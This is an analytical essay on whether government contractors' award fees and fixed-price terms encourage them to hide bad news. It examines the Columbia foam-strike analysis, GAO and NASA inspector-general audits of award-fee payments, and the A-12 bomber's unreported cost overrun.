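The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven people aboard. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the foam breached the front edge of the left wing, which let in superheated air during re-entry. Engineers saw the strike on film the day after launch. A team from NASA, Boeing and United Space Alliance then spent a week analyzing it and told NASA's managers that it did not endanger the flight.

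United Space Alliance ran much of the shuttle's day-to-day operation. Thiokol was working for a fee set by formula when it reversed its advice before the Challenger launch, but NASA graded United Space Alliance every six months and based part of its pay on the grade. If discretionary fees lead contractors to soften bad news, Columbia is a natural place to look for the effect.

### What NASA handed over

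According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), in 1994 NASA was managing 86 shuttle contracts with 56 firms and began to consider combining them. An advisory committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early space flight, recommended in 1995 that a single company run the shuttle with much less NASA oversight, because the vehicle had become "mature and reliable". NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel replied that this assumption "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps".

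José Garcia, a senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center, raised a more specific objection in a letter to President Clinton. A team of government engineers and a team of contractors had always checked each other's work on the shuttle. Garcia thought this was the main reason the shuttle had a better record than other launch vehicles, and he feared that NASA was about to give it up to save money.

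Lockheed Martin and Rockwell, which already held most of the operations work, formed United Space Alliance as equal owners to compete for NASA's new Space Flight Operations Contract. The contract began in October 1996 with a six-year term, and Boeing took over Rockwell's half of the company that December. In 2002 NASA extended the contract for two years, which brought its estimated value to $12.8 billion, and there was an option for another two. United Space Alliance had about 10,000 employees.

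The contractor's employees inspected and modified the orbiters, installed the engines, assembled the boosters, trained the astronauts and planned the missions. They also took over some safety inspections that NASA employees used to do. NASA still owned the shuttles, managed the overall safety process, audited the contractor and decided whether to launch, but the number of its own employees on the program fell from 3,781 in 1993 to 1,718 in 2002.

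### How NASA graded the company

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Maintenance, Material, and Management Inputs* (2003) estimates that United Space Alliance could earn about $900 million in total fees, roughly 10 percent of the contract's target value. A group of the board's investigators wrote this appendix, and the full board did not necessarily share its conclusions. The appendix puts the award fee, the largest part of the total, at over $500 million for the first six years. The payments it reports imply something nearer $300 million, so the higher figure probably includes the separate fees for each flight.

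NASA divided the award fee among these areas:

| Area | Weight |
|---|---|
| Management effectiveness, including cost control | 25% |
| Operational safety | 20% |
| Quality | 20% |
| Use of small businesses | 15% |
| Schedule | 5% |
| Manifest (the program of planned flights) | 5% |
| Supportability | 5% |
| Cost of certain work | 5% |

Safety and quality together counted for 40 percent, while schedule and manifest counted for 10. Hiring small businesses counted for three times as much as keeping to the schedule. On paper, the fee favored a contractor that put safety ahead of the launch date.

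The scoring worked less well than the weights. Twelve or thirteen NASA technical managers each graded their own part of the work from 0 to 100. NASA averaged the grades, weighting each by that part's share of the budget, and officials then settled the final score. A score of 85 earned 85 percent of the period's available money, and a score below 61 earned nothing. Over the first twelve periods, the final scores ranged from 80 to 91 and averaged 85.

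The company's award fee depended on a weighted average of managers' grades, so a failing grade in one area could have little effect on it. For April to September 2000, the vehicle engineering manager gave the company a failing 60 because it had missed corrosion during an inspection and had overseen Columbia's overhaul poorly. Under a separate contract for that work, a 60 would have meant no award fee. But vehicle engineering counted for only 22 percent of the average, which came out at 79, and the company earned over $21 million. On those figures, a full score was worth about $27 million and each point about $270,000, so the failing grade cost the company roughly $1.4 million compared with a grade in line with the others. Individual managers gave grades below 80 on 24 occasions in six years, but the final score never fell below 80.

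United Space Alliance could also earn performance fees on each flight. It had to pass a series of safety "gates" before it could earn any, and NASA then paid for results such as an on-time launch and a successful landing. By the time of the investigation, the company had earned over $207 million in these fees and had lost about $12 million on six flights. The three largest losses, about $2.9 million each, followed wiring damage caused by poor workmanship. The company also lost $1 million for a 24-hour launch delay, nearly as much as it had lost for a failing grade in engineering. The schedule therefore mattered more to the company's profit than the schedule's 5 percent share of the award fee suggests.

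The company also kept 35 cents of every dollar it saved against the target cost. By then NASA had dropped this kind of reward from its contract for the booster motors because officials feared further staff cuts would increase risk.

The contract contained a penalty for a catastrophic loss, as several shuttle contracts did after Challenger. Under some of them, the contractor forfeited all the fees earned in the period of the loss, which for United Space Alliance would have meant at least the award fee of about $27 million. The current contract for the external tank had a smaller penalty. The investigators give it as $5 million for a death or the loss of an orbiter and $10 million for a mere mission failure, but they probably transposed the two figures. The penalty did not apply to Columbia's tank, which Lockheed Martin had made under an earlier contract. Lockheed Martin had asked for considerably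 higher fees in return for accepting such a clause, and NASA decided that the clause was not worth the price.

In the payoff model, suppose that a warning would annoy NASA enough to take ten points off the company's score for one period, at a cost of $2.7 million. If losing a shuttle would certainly cost the company $27 million and nothing else, a purely selfish company would keep quiet about any danger it thought had less than a 10 percent chance of destroying one. But the safety panel had warned in 1995 that one more accident would kill the shuttle program, and United Space Alliance had been created for that program. If an accident also cost it two years of fees, at about $150 million a year, the threshold would fall below 1 percent, so the threat to the company's survival was a much stronger reason to speak up than the written penalty.

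### The analysis of the foam strike

United Space Alliance classified the strike as "out of family", meaning outside previous experience. Its contract required a joint investigation of any strike classified this way, so Pam Madera, one of its engineering managers, co-led the Debris Assessment Team with Rodney Rocha of NASA. Boeing supplied the analysts who estimated the damage. The safety representative came from another contractor, Science Applications International Corporation.

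Boeing's engineers started at once and worked through a holiday weekend, although a senior manager at United Space Alliance had told NASA that the problem could wait. They estimated from the films that a block of foam up to 20 inches long had hit the wing at about 750 feet per second. The board later found these estimates remarkably accurate.

Estimating the damage was harder. The analysts used Crater, a formula that predicts how deep a piece of debris will dig into the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside. Engineers had checked Crater against pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam that hit Columbia was about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the size of the largest piece checked, and the team thought at the time that it might be 640 times the size. The Boeing engineer who ran the formula had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it here.

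Boeing had just finished moving this work from Huntington Beach, California, to Houston, and Columbia's final mission was the first that the Houston team handled alone. More experienced staff in Huntington Beach had performed or overseen the work on every earlier flight. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the contractual arrangements for the move were part of the reason that the Houston team did not make full use of their experience. The arrangements therefore affected the analysis by limiting who was available to do it.

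Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile, which was alarming. The team set the result aside because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces and did not account for the tile's dense lower layer. These were reasonable points about small pieces of debris, but nobody had tested whether they held for a block of this size.

The front edge of the wing, where the foam struck, had panels of reinforced carbon instead of tiles. For these panels, the analysts used a similar formula based on tests with ice. It predicted that debris would go through a panel at angles above 15 degrees, and one of the team's scenarios had the foam hitting a panel at 21 degrees. The analysts reasoned that foam was less dense than ice and so would not penetrate at that angle. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but the team did not analyze the panels further.

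The Debris Assessment Team knew that pictures of the wing in orbit would reduce the uncertainty, and at its first formal meeting, on January 21, every member supported asking an outside agency for them. Rocha sent the request to NASA's engineering managers. Bob White, a manager at United Space Alliance, separately telephoned a NASA official on behalf of employees who were worried. The next day Linda Ham, who chaired NASA's Mission Management Team, stopped the inquiries that the Defense Department had begun. Ham had asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and none said they did, but she had not asked the Debris Assessment Team.

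One of those managers was Loren Shriver, United Space Alliance's deputy program manager for the shuttle. A NASA log records Shriver, Ham and another NASA manager as saying there was no need for pictures. Another manager at the company told Madera that NASA would seek pictures only if the need was "mandatory". The team could not show that it was, because it needed the pictures to find out how bad the damage was. Its members discussed adding a slide about the pictures to their briefing but eventually dropped the idea.

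### What the managers heard and asked

Boeing and United Space Alliance engineers presented the results at 7:00 a.m. on January 24 to Don McCormack, the NASA manager who ran the engineering support room for the flight. So many people came that some stood in the hallway. The presenters went through five scenarios. They stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that they had used Crater far outside its tested range, but concluded that the analysis did not show a danger to the flight. They said little about the carbon panels.

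An hour later McCormack summarized the briefing for the Mission Management Team, without the charts. Before he spoke, another official had reported telling the crew there were no concerns about the strike. McCormack told the managers there was "a lot of uncertainty" about how big the debris was, where it had hit and at what angle. He added that there might be significant tile damage but that the analysis did not indicate a burn-through.

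Ham's questions were mostly requests for confirmation. She asked whether no burn-through meant no catastrophic damage, and whether the heating damage would mean replacing a tile. When McCormack mentioned significant damage again, Ham asked what that meant. Told that a large piece of tile might be missing, she asked whether this would affect only the work between flights, and McCormack said yes. Calvin Schomburg, a NASA expert on the tiles, said he saw no danger to the flight, though some people listening by telephone could not hear him. No one asked how the team had reached its answer or what would follow if its assumptions were wrong. The official minutes did not mention the foam.

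By then it may already have been too late for a rescue. At the board's request, NASA later studied whether a second shuttle, Atlantis, could have fetched the crew, and found that this would have been challenging but feasible. Managers would have had to establish the damage before the seventh day of the flight, January 22. The lost pictures therefore mattered more than the mild briefing two days later.

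### Whether the fee changed the message

The contractors knew that a very large piece of foam had hit the wing, that two formulas had predicted penetration, and that they had discounted both results partly on judgment. They did not know that the wing had a hole in it. They told McCormack about much of this uncertainty but left out most of what concerned the carbon panels, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that nobody ever presented the assumptions in full to NASA's managers. This softened the message, though the people who gave it seem to have believed its conclusion. When Rocha had doubts on January 26, Boeing's engineers said they were confident in their analysis, and Rocha then wrote to NASA managers that there was no safety issue.

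NASA could have lowered the company's score, declined to extend its contract after 2004, or changed the arrangement entirely, since it was studying at the time whether public or private managers should run the shuttle. But it is hard to see how staying silent about the foam would have protected the company from any of this. Requesting photographs would have cost it almost nothing, and it had a financial stake in a successful landing. The most plausible financial motive for silence is that a finding that foam was dangerous might have delayed the next launch and cost the company part of a performance fee. No document or testimony in the board's account of the flight suggests that anyone at the company was thinking about that.

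Shriver's answer is the closest this case comes to a contractor deferring to its customer. Shriver, a senior manager, told NASA that there was no need for pictures, while the company's own engineers wanted them. But Ham had asked about official requests, and Shriver said he was not aware of any. White, who worked for the same company, had already called NASA to ask how to get the pictures. If the company had been worried about its fee, it would have had more reason to stop White's call than to let Shriver speak.

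A comparison with NASA's own employees is more informative, because they had no fee or contract to lose. Rocha drafted an e-mail calling the refusal of pictures wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", then showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He later explained that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. At NASA's Langley center in Virginia, Robert Daugherty simulated landings with two flat tires, which the damage could have caused. He sent the favorable results widely but the worst ones only to his own managers and a few engineers in Houston. Members of the Debris Assessment Team told the board that raising contrary views about safety might have exposed them to ridicule from peers and managers. Civil servants and contractors held back in much the same way, and the fear they described was of being judged. NASA's engineers did depend on their managers for their careers, so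 the comparison doesn't rule out other kinds of dependence, but it weakens the case that contractors withheld bad news to protect their fee.

The beliefs of the customer, NASA, explain more. Foam had come off the tank on many earlier flights. Only two missions before, it had dented equipment on a booster, and a formal review had then cleared the shuttle to keep flying. Calling foam a danger now would have contradicted a decision that many of the managers had just helped to make. On January 21 Ham described the reasoning behind that decision as "lousy", but she was concerned about the next launch and thought little could be done for Columbia anyway. The next day she asked two colleagues whether they could say that foam's density was too low for lost foam ever to endanger the orbiter. One of them, Lambert Austin, answered "NO" and explained at length how it could. Meanwhile Schomburg, a NASA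 employee, had been telling managers that the strike was a maintenance problem.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board made 29 findings about decisions during the flight and did not mention the fee in any of them. It found that managers went into the mission believing that foam was not a safety issue, that a trusted expert confirmed this early and without analysis, and that the managers then required engineers to prove the shuttle unsafe. Boisjoly and his colleagues had faced the same demand before Challenger. The board also called the attitudes of both managers and engineers "clearly overconfident", so it did not portray the contractors' engineers as having seen the danger and hidden it.

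The investigators who studied the fees wrote in an appendix for the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that it was "extremely difficult to assign any causal relationship to the contract structure". They suggested only that bundling so much work together might give a contractor conflicting priorities. The award fee is only weakly linked to what the contractors reported about the foam, whereas there is strong evidence that their customer, NASA, had already made up its mind.

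The Columbia case shows how easily one can wrongly blame a contractor's dependence on its customer. Someone who knew only that NASA graded the company at its discretion, and that the company's engineers gave a reassuring briefing about a fatal hole, would probably have blamed the company's fee for the briefing. The case should lower confidence in similar arguments about suppliers whose internal messages never became public.

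The contract may have done harm in the way Garcia feared. NASA had given up many of the people who used to check its contractors' work, and even the safety representative on the Debris Assessment Team, who agreed with the analysis, worked for a contractor. But this explanation also has limits, because NASA still had engineers in Houston and at Langley who were worried about the wing, and its managers did not ask them.

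The investigators proposed dividing the award fee among the technical managers, so that a failing grade in one area would cost the company a substantial sum. The missed corrosion of 2000 would then have cost the company more, but the change would not have influenced engineers who believed their own analysis or managers who did not want to hear more. For those problems, the board recommended that NASA train its mission managers alongside its contractors on simulated emergencies with many unknowns. It also recommended that NASA arrange for pictures of every shuttle in orbit as a standard requirement, so that engineers would not have to prove a danger existed before they could look for it.

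## Award fees paid regardless of results

United Space Alliance's steadily high award-fee scores were typical. Auditors who have examined hundreds of award-fee decisions find that federal agencies usually pay about 90% of the money available, even to contractors that are years late or far over budget. If agencies rarely withhold the fee, contractors have less reason to hide bad news to protect it.

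### How officials decide the fee

Officials may change the criteria in an award-fee plan, and the weight given to each, from one period to the next. GAO describes the usual procedure at the Defense Department. When a period ends, the officials who monitor the work report on it, and program staff turn their reports into a briefing for an evaluation board. The contractor may submit an assessment of its own work and brief the board in person. The board then recommends a rating to a fee-determining official, who usually works outside the program and outranks the board's members. The contractor can appeal the official's first decision only to that same official.

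On major weapons programs, most board members come from the program office. They know the work best, but a low score for the contractor may also reflect badly on the program they run.

About 60 percent of the department's cost-plus-award-fee contracts had no guaranteed base fee, so the award fee was often the contractor's only profit. Rollover weakened the power this seemed to give the customer, because it let officials move unearned fees to a later period and give the contractor another chance to earn them. If a contractor earned $8.5 million from a $10 million pool, for example, the official could add the other $1.5 million to a later pool. Defense officials valued rollover as a way to keep leverage. The armed services' guidance said to use it rarely, but GAO estimated that 52 percent of award-fee contracts used it. In periods when officials rolled fees over, they gave contractors a second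 chance at an average of 86 percent of the unearned fee.

### GAO's sample of defense contracts

These estimates come from GAO's 2005 study, which used a probability sample of 93 contracts. GAO drew them from 597 Defense Department contracts with award or incentive fees that were active in fiscal years 1999 to 2003 and had at least one transaction of $10 million or more. It included the 12 largest contracts and chose the rest at random. Sixty-six of the 93 had award fees, and GAO obtained complete payment records for 63 of those, covering 572 evaluation periods.

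The department had paid a median of 90 percent of the available fee. Contractors received 70 percent or less in only 9 percent of evaluation periods, and nothing in 1 percent. GAO estimated that the department had paid about $8 billion in award fees on the whole group of contracts, give or take a quarter. It is easy to misread this as $8 billion wasted, but the figure includes fees for work that went well. GAO's complaint was that the department paid most of the fee whether a program went well or badly, as it did on four large programs that were in trouble:

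| Program | Rise in development cost | Delay | Award fee paid to main contractor | Share of available fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 41% | 33 months | $202.5 million | 85% |
| F/A-22 fighter | 47% | 27 months | $848.7 million | 91% |
| Joint Strike Fighter | 30% | 11 months | $494.0 million | 100% |
| Space-Based Infrared System High (missile-warning satellites) | 99.5% | Over 12 months | $160.4 million | 74% |

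The Army canceled the Comanche in 2004. The Joint Strike Fighter's figure is 100 percent partly because GAO left unearned fees out of the total as long as the contractor could still earn them through rollover.

Payments were high partly because many plans did not grade results. On one Navy shipbuilding contract, half of the award fee, or $28 million, depended on management, which included how responsive the contractor was to officials and how promptly it delivered data. A contractor could do well on these criteria by being easy to deal with, even as the ship fell behind schedule. Plans were also generous toward ordinary work. GAO told the Senate in 2006 that about half of the sampled contracts allowed 70 percent or more of the fee for performance that was merely acceptable or satisfactory.

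A program can be late or expensive even if its contractor worked well. GAO blamed much of the trouble on the Defense Department, which started programs with unrealistic estimates, unsettled requirements and immature technology. Some contractors may have earned high ratings on programs that were bound to fail.

### Reform, and what it left alone

NASA had already banned rollover on service contracts, but it also paid generous fees. GAO's *NASA Procurement* (2007) examined ten of the agency's largest award-fee contracts. On one, for a system to handle data from Earth-observing satellites, NASA paid 97 percent of the available fee although the work finished more than two years late. Nextgov's *GAO* (2007), a news report on the audit, puts the fee at $103.2 million and the rise in the contract's cost at from $766 million to $1.2 billion. NASA officials told GAO they were satisfied with the results.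 On another contract, they had graded the contractor on 108 subfactors in a single year, so no single failure was likely to affect the fee much.

The rules changed quickly after GAO's first report. In March 2006 the Defense Department told its programs to limit rollover, and in April 2007 it barred any award fee for unsatisfactory work and capped the fee for satisfactory work at half the available amount. NASA's *Award Fee Administrative Changes* (2007) required officials to document that an award-fee contract's benefits justified its costs. The White House budget office sent similar guidance to all agencies that December, and in October 2008 Congress ordered changes to the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Congress had also cut the Joint Strike Fighter's budget by almost $65 million in one year because the program had rolled over unpaid fees, according to GAO's *Using Award and Incentive Fees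 Appropriately*.

GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2009) checked the effect on 100 contracts at five agencies. Only 4 percent of the Defense Department programs in the sample still used rollover, and GAO expected the change to save more than $450 million by October 2010. One satellite contractor was denied a $10 million fee because its work was unsatisfactory. It wrote to ask for another chance to earn the fee, and the program refused.

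But first-time scores stayed high. The median payment was 91 percent of the available fee at the Energy Department, 95 percent at Health and Human Services and 83 percent at Homeland Security. The Defense Department's own figure for 2007 was 93 percent.

### Moon rockets and spacesuits

Recent audits by NASA's inspector general describe much the same problem. NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of Space Launch System Block 1B Development* (2024) reports that government inspectors sent Boeing 71 formal requests in two years to correct quality problems at the plant where it builds NASA's moon rocket. The auditors recommended financial penalties, but NASA refused. According to Zafar's *Boeing's Woes Deepen As Report Identifies Problems With NASA's Moon Rocket Contract*, NASA replied that such penalties were outside the contract and that it could already withhold award fees for poor quality.

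In practice, NASA may not withhold the award fee. NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of ISS Extravehicular Activity Spacesuits* (2025) examined Collins Aerospace, which maintains the suits that astronauts wear outside the International Space Station. Through fiscal year 2024, Collins had earned 90 percent of its available award fee. A single category combining quality, schedule, business management and safety makes up 65 percent of its score.

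In November 2024 NASA's evaluators wrote that Collins's failure to manage its subcontractors' schedules had increased the risk to spacewalks. The company had not delivered 138 items due since fiscal year 2017. The evaluators still recommended a score of 90 for that category. In the nine periods the auditors reviewed, the recommended score fell below 90 only once, to 89. NASA was stricter about cost, giving Collins a 50 in three of the last four periods, but the overruns continued.

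NASA officials said the overall scores were fair to the whole contract, which includes helping to run spacewalks as they happen. They consistently praised that work. NASA OIG thought the officials gave it too much weight and questioned every award fee from fiscal years 2020 through 2024. Collins denied that its fees were inflated and argued that changing them would not bring back suppliers of parts for a suit designed more than 50 years ago. It also said its on-time delivery rate had been 70 percent, not the 4 percent the auditors quoted from a NASA letter. Collins says it and NASA have since amended the fee plan in line with the audit.

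### Two readings of a high score

These audits can be read as reassuring about contractors' candor, whatever they imply about the use of public money. A contractor that will get about 90 percent of its fee almost regardless of results has little reason to hide a problem to protect that fee.

The other reading is that where nearly everyone scores in the nineties, a score of 80 is a rebuke that officials may remember when they choose the next contractor. An Air Force contracting official told GAO that a contractor "has to do a pretty bad job" to be rated "good". A contractor rated "good" on that program still earned more than 85 percent of the fee, so the rebuke would have hurt more than the lost money.

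Customers may give high scores because they forgive bad news or because contractors never tell them any, and the scores alone don't show which. Cases in which the customer already knew the bad news are more useful. The Defense Department had reset the F/A-22's cost and schedule targets 14 times, so it almost certainly knew about the trouble, and it still paid 91 percent of the available fee. NASA's evaluators listed Collins's failures in their own reports and still recommended scores of about 90.

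Collins found some of these failures itself. In 2020 it discovered that an expired part was still in use on a spare spacesuit torso aboard the station. Its managers also learned, two years late, of an internal memo that recommended cutting a critical component's lifespan from 15 years to 3. NASA recommended scores of 94, 90 and 90 for the periods in which these two problems and a delivery of wrongly assembled parts came to light. NASA OIG considers those scores too lenient, but they also mean that Collins lost little or no fee when its mistakes came out.

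Defense officials told GAO that contractors did earn less when their cost or schedule efficiency fell below 90 percent. The way boards set fees may also discourage contractors from disclosing problems. Research that GAO reviewed found that many officials began by assuming the contractor should get the full fee, then made deductions for specific failures. Under that approach, a contractor that reports a problem gives the board a possible reason to cut its fee.

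Still, the deductions are usually small, so the second reading depends on how they affect renewal. In a hypothetical case, a three-point deduction from a $10 million pool costs the contractor $300,000. If it also lowers the chance of a $50 million renewal by 2 percentage points, it costs another $1 million on average. There is some evidence that contractors think this way. GAO cites studies of incentive fees, some from the 1960s, which concluded that winning future contracts can matter more to a contractor than extra profit. In the 2005 study, officials believed that fees had improved performance on 77 percent of contracts, and cited as evidence that contractors' managers were more attentive to them. Contractors that were going to get most of the money anyway may have been protecting their relationship with the customer, though the officials may also have overstated how well their own system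 worked.

Occasionally, a contractor's scores are explicitly tied to renewal of its contract. The California Institute of Technology runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA, and in 2009 NASA OIG warned that it could have received both a fee and a contract extension on the basis of doubtful scores. Agencies also rate contractors in a database that other agencies can read, so a poor rating from one agency may affect a contractor's business with another.

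But a customer's displeasure matters less when the customer has no other supplier. NASA lowered Collins's ratings in that database and some of its award-fee scores, and NASA OIG found that neither improved the company's performance. NASA has given Collins follow-on spacesuit contracts without competition since 1988, and estimated that changing contractors would take three years and cost more than $100 million. Contractors probably fear a low score more when a rival is ready to take over, but these audits provide the least evidence about such cases.

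On balance, the evidence favors the first reading for the fee itself. Customers went on paying most of it after they learned of serious problems, so the fee gave contractors only a modest reason to hide them. The second reading remains plausible for contracts that a rival could win, but no audit described here shows that a low score cost a contractor a renewal, or that fear of a low score led a contractor to withhold a warning. GAO and NASA OIG compared fees with cost, schedule and quality. They did not set out to learn what contractors knew and when they told their customers, so their audits are poor evidence of concealment, though they are good evidence of how much of the fee customers withheld.

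### Paying for candor

Under most of the reforms since 2005, agencies are supposed to pay for results instead of effort. This makes candor harder to reward, because an early warning is not a result. A contractor that reports a flaw and delays delivery to repair it may earn less under a results-based plan than one that delivers on time without mentioning the flaw.

An agency could instead score contractors directly on early disclosure of problems. Officials at all five agencies in GAO's 2009 study wanted part of the fee to depend on a judgment of how the contractor identified and handled problems. They could not show that this worked, because none of the agencies had a method for measuring whether award fees improved performance.

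A contractor that reports nothing is hard to score. Suppose a $10 million pool is divided into 100 points, 10 of them for disclosure, and a contractor has found a flaw that would lose it 15 points for quality. If the contractor stays silent, the board sees neither the flaw nor the failure to disclose it, so the contractor keeps all 25 points, worth $2.5 million. If it reports the flaw, it keeps only the 10 points for disclosure, worth $1 million. The board could refuse disclosure points to contractors that report nothing, but then it would be paying them to report trivial problems.

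A customer can also punish silence once it comes to light, but may reduce the penalty because of the contractor's other work. A contractor that maintained aircraft for Customs and Border Protection switched to a costlier way of disposing of hazardous waste, to reduce its own risks, without consulting the agency. The evaluators called this egregious but gave the contractor the lowest score that still earned a fee, because they did not want to ignore its other work. The contractor received no fee in two later periods, after it had failed to respond to other criticism.

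A stronger version lets the customer take back fees it has already paid. GAO describes a missile program whose plan allowed this if deficiencies or overruns appeared later. Under such a clause, a contractor that hides a defect cannot count on keeping its fee. But an honest contractor that discovers an old mistake also loses money by reporting it. The clause would encourage more candor if the customer took back the fee only when the contractor had known of the problem and kept quiet, though the customer would then have to prove what the contractor knew.

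Auditors have a point that rollover weakens discipline, but it also gives contractors less to fear from reporting problems. A contractor that loses $1.5 million after admitting a problem could earn the money back by fixing it. NASA still does something similar on hardware contracts, where it pays interim fees and then grades the whole job at the end. NASA OIG's *NASA's Use of Award-Fee Contracts* (2013) describes how Aerojet earned 84 percent of the interim fees on a satellite instrument that ran into delays and rising costs. The company replaced its managers, the instrument worked flawlessly in orbit, and NASA raised the total to 95 percent. The auditors called this rollover under another name, and federal rules forbid rollover. NASA replied that a contractor has not earned any fee until the final grade.

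Another approach is to pay for a public demonstration, so that the customer does not have to rely on what the contractor chooses to report. The Missile Defense Agency did this with its Airborne Laser, after the contractor had received 95 percent of the available fee under an earlier plan. The revised plan paid for a successful demonstration by December 2004, and the contractor received none of the $73.6 million because it did not achieve one. The change made the payments match the results, but it did not fix the program's problems, and the cost ceiling rose from about $2 billion to $3.6 billion.

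A demonstration can also give a contractor a reason to keep its doubts to itself beforehand. For another missile defense system, the same agency offered $25 million for a successful flight test and charged $15 million for a miss. If there is only one test and postponing it earns nothing, a contractor that cares only about the fee should go ahead whenever it thinks the chance of success is above 37.5 percent. An engineer's estimate of 50 percent would be important information, but the company would have a financial reason not to pass it on.

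A customer could also make safety a condition of any fee, as NASA did with United Space Alliance's fees for each flight. This avoids the problem with Collins's plan, in which good work elsewhere can make up for a safety lapse. But if the condition is that no accident or safety violation occurs, it discourages reporting, as the Defense Department's health and safety clause can. A contractor expecting $9 million from a $10 million pool would lose the entire $9 million by reporting a violation that its customer might never have found. It would be better to make the fee depend on prompt reporting, and to withhold it when the customer learns from someone else about a danger the contractor knew of.

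## The A-12 bomber and the overrun nobody reported

The A-12 was a stealth bomber that the Navy planned to fly from aircraft carriers. On April 26, 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney endorsed the program before Congress. Five weeks later its makers, General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas, told the Navy that they could not build it on time, to specification or for the agreed price.

Officials tend to pay award fees whatever the results, but the A-12's contract made the two companies pay for their largest overruns, so they had far more to lose than a contractor working for an award fee. The bad news concerned cost, schedule and performance rather than a danger to life. An overrun also comes out eventually because somebody has to pay the bills, whereas a weak joint may never fail. The case is therefore better evidence of how suppliers forecast than of how they handle hazards.

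### Who paid for an overrun

The Navy signed the development contract in January 1988. It called for eight aircraft for flight tests and five for ground tests, with a first flight in June 1990. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991), the two sides agreed on a target cost of $3.981 billion and a profit of $398 million, for a target price of $4.379 billion. They also set a ceiling price of $4.777 billion.

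This was a fixed-price incentive contract, which combines the sharing formula of an incentive fee with a limit on what the customer pays. For every dollar of cost above the target, the Navy would pay 60 cents more and the contractors would lose 40 cents of profit. Once the price reached the ceiling, the contractors would bear every further dollar themselves. Leaving out adjustments for inflation, the usual formula gives these results:

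| Final cost | Navy pays | Contractors' result |
|---|---|---|
| $3.981 billion (target) | $4.379 billion | $398 million profit |
| $4.400 billion | $4.630 billion | $230 million profit |
| $4.644 billion | $4.777 billion (ceiling) | $133 million profit |
| $4.777 billion | $4.777 billion | No profit or loss |
| $5.777 billion | $4.777 billion | $1 billion loss |

GAO's *A-12 Contract and Material* (1991) says that cost sharing started at the target price instead of the target cost, which is probably a simplification. Either way, a cost $1 billion above the ceiling meant a $1 billion loss. The companies had agreed to split profits and losses about equally, so each would lose about $500 million.

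They accepted this risk on an airplane that nobody had built, even as a prototype. In return they stood to gain large production orders, since the Navy originally planned to buy 858 planes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) reports that the Navy had imposed a fixed price to control weapons costs, and that industry and Pentagon officials later thought it too inflexible for work so close to the limits of technology.

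Each month the Navy reimbursed 80 percent of the contractors' costs, and it paid the other 20 percent when they completed a planned step, such as a design review. But if the forecast final cost rose above the ceiling, federal rules required the Navy to reduce the monthly payments so that it would not finance the contractors' loss. When officials finally did this in September 1990, they counted only 90.4 percent of the costs. On $100 million of spending, the monthly payment would fall from $80 million to about $72 million. A forecast above the ceiling therefore reduced the contractors' cash immediately, long before they bore the loss itself.

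### What the monthly reports showed

The estimate at completion is a forecast of a contract's total cost. To make one, a contractor first sets a budget for each piece of the job. As the work proceeds, it divides the budgeted cost of all the finished work by the actual cost of that work to get an index of efficiency. An index of 0.77 means that each dollar spent has bought 77 cents' worth of budgeted work.

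That was the A-12's index in April 1990, when the work was 37 percent complete and the contractors reported being $459 million over budget so far. These figures come from *An Analysis of Cost Overruns on Defense Acquisition Contracts*, one of several studies by David Christensen, an accounting professor who then taught at the Air Force Institute of Technology. The rounded figures imply that the contractors had spent about $2 billion on work budgeted at $1.54 billion, out of a total budget of about $4.15 billion.

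At the same efficiency, the remaining $2.61 billion of budgeted work would have cost about $3.4 billion ($2.61 billion divided by 0.77). Adding the $2 billion already spent gives an estimate at completion of $5.4 billion, roughly $600 million above the ceiling.

The contractors instead forecast a final overrun of $354 million, $105 million less than their overrun to date. That implied a total cost of about $4.5 billion, safely under the ceiling. To achieve it, they would have had to complete $1.04 of budgeted work for every remaining dollar they spent, after completing 77 cents' worth per dollar until then. Nobody in the program seems to have had a good explanation of how they would do it.

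The contractors did tell the Navy how far over budget they were, but in the same reports they gave a forecast that made the overrun look harmless. Anyone who read both numbers could see the problem. However, the A-12 was so secret that few people were allowed to see the reports, and even the Pentagon's own cost analysts, who routinely checked such reports on other programs, were kept out.

### The spring of 1990

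The Navy had already received warnings from inside the Defense Department. In 1989 one of its cost analysts calculated that the contract could exceed the ceiling by $200 million. That October the Pentagon comptroller's office drafted a budget decision that projected the contract would exceed the ceiling by $500 million and run a year late. The office withdrew the draft after the Navy secretary and John Betti, the under secretary of defense for acquisition, disagreed with it. In December Cheney ordered a review of the A-12 and three other aircraft, and the program manager assured the reviewers that the A-12 would finish below its ceiling.

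On March 26, 1990, Betti's deputy, Donald Yockey, got access to the A-12's cost reports for Gary Christle, who headed the Pentagon's cost management office. Wayne Abba worked for Christle and later testified for the government in the lawsuit over the contract. Abba (2026) writes in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* that one of their colleagues saw the data first and called the contract a disaster. Within about a day, Christle had checked the figures and reported that the cost would exceed the ceiling by at least $1 billion.

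The number then went up the Pentagon's chain of command without causing much alarm. On March 28 Christle's superior told Cheney that costs might go "a few hundred million over ceiling". Christle briefed the Navy's program manager on March 29 and Betti on April 4, and Cheney heard the $1 billion figure on April 5. Betti did not pursue the matter. He later explained that the figure didn't match the Navy's data and that he saw Christle as a "new kid on the block" on the A-12.

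Betti had wanted to call the heads of the two companies at once. Abba reports that Christle, Yockey and Christle's superior advised him to wait because the Pentagon was negotiating sensitive changes to the contract. They wanted to use those talks to bring the cost problem into the open. Their reasoning is understandable, but as a result, for nine days nobody at Betti's level asked the contractors about an overrun that his own staff had calculated from the contractors' data.

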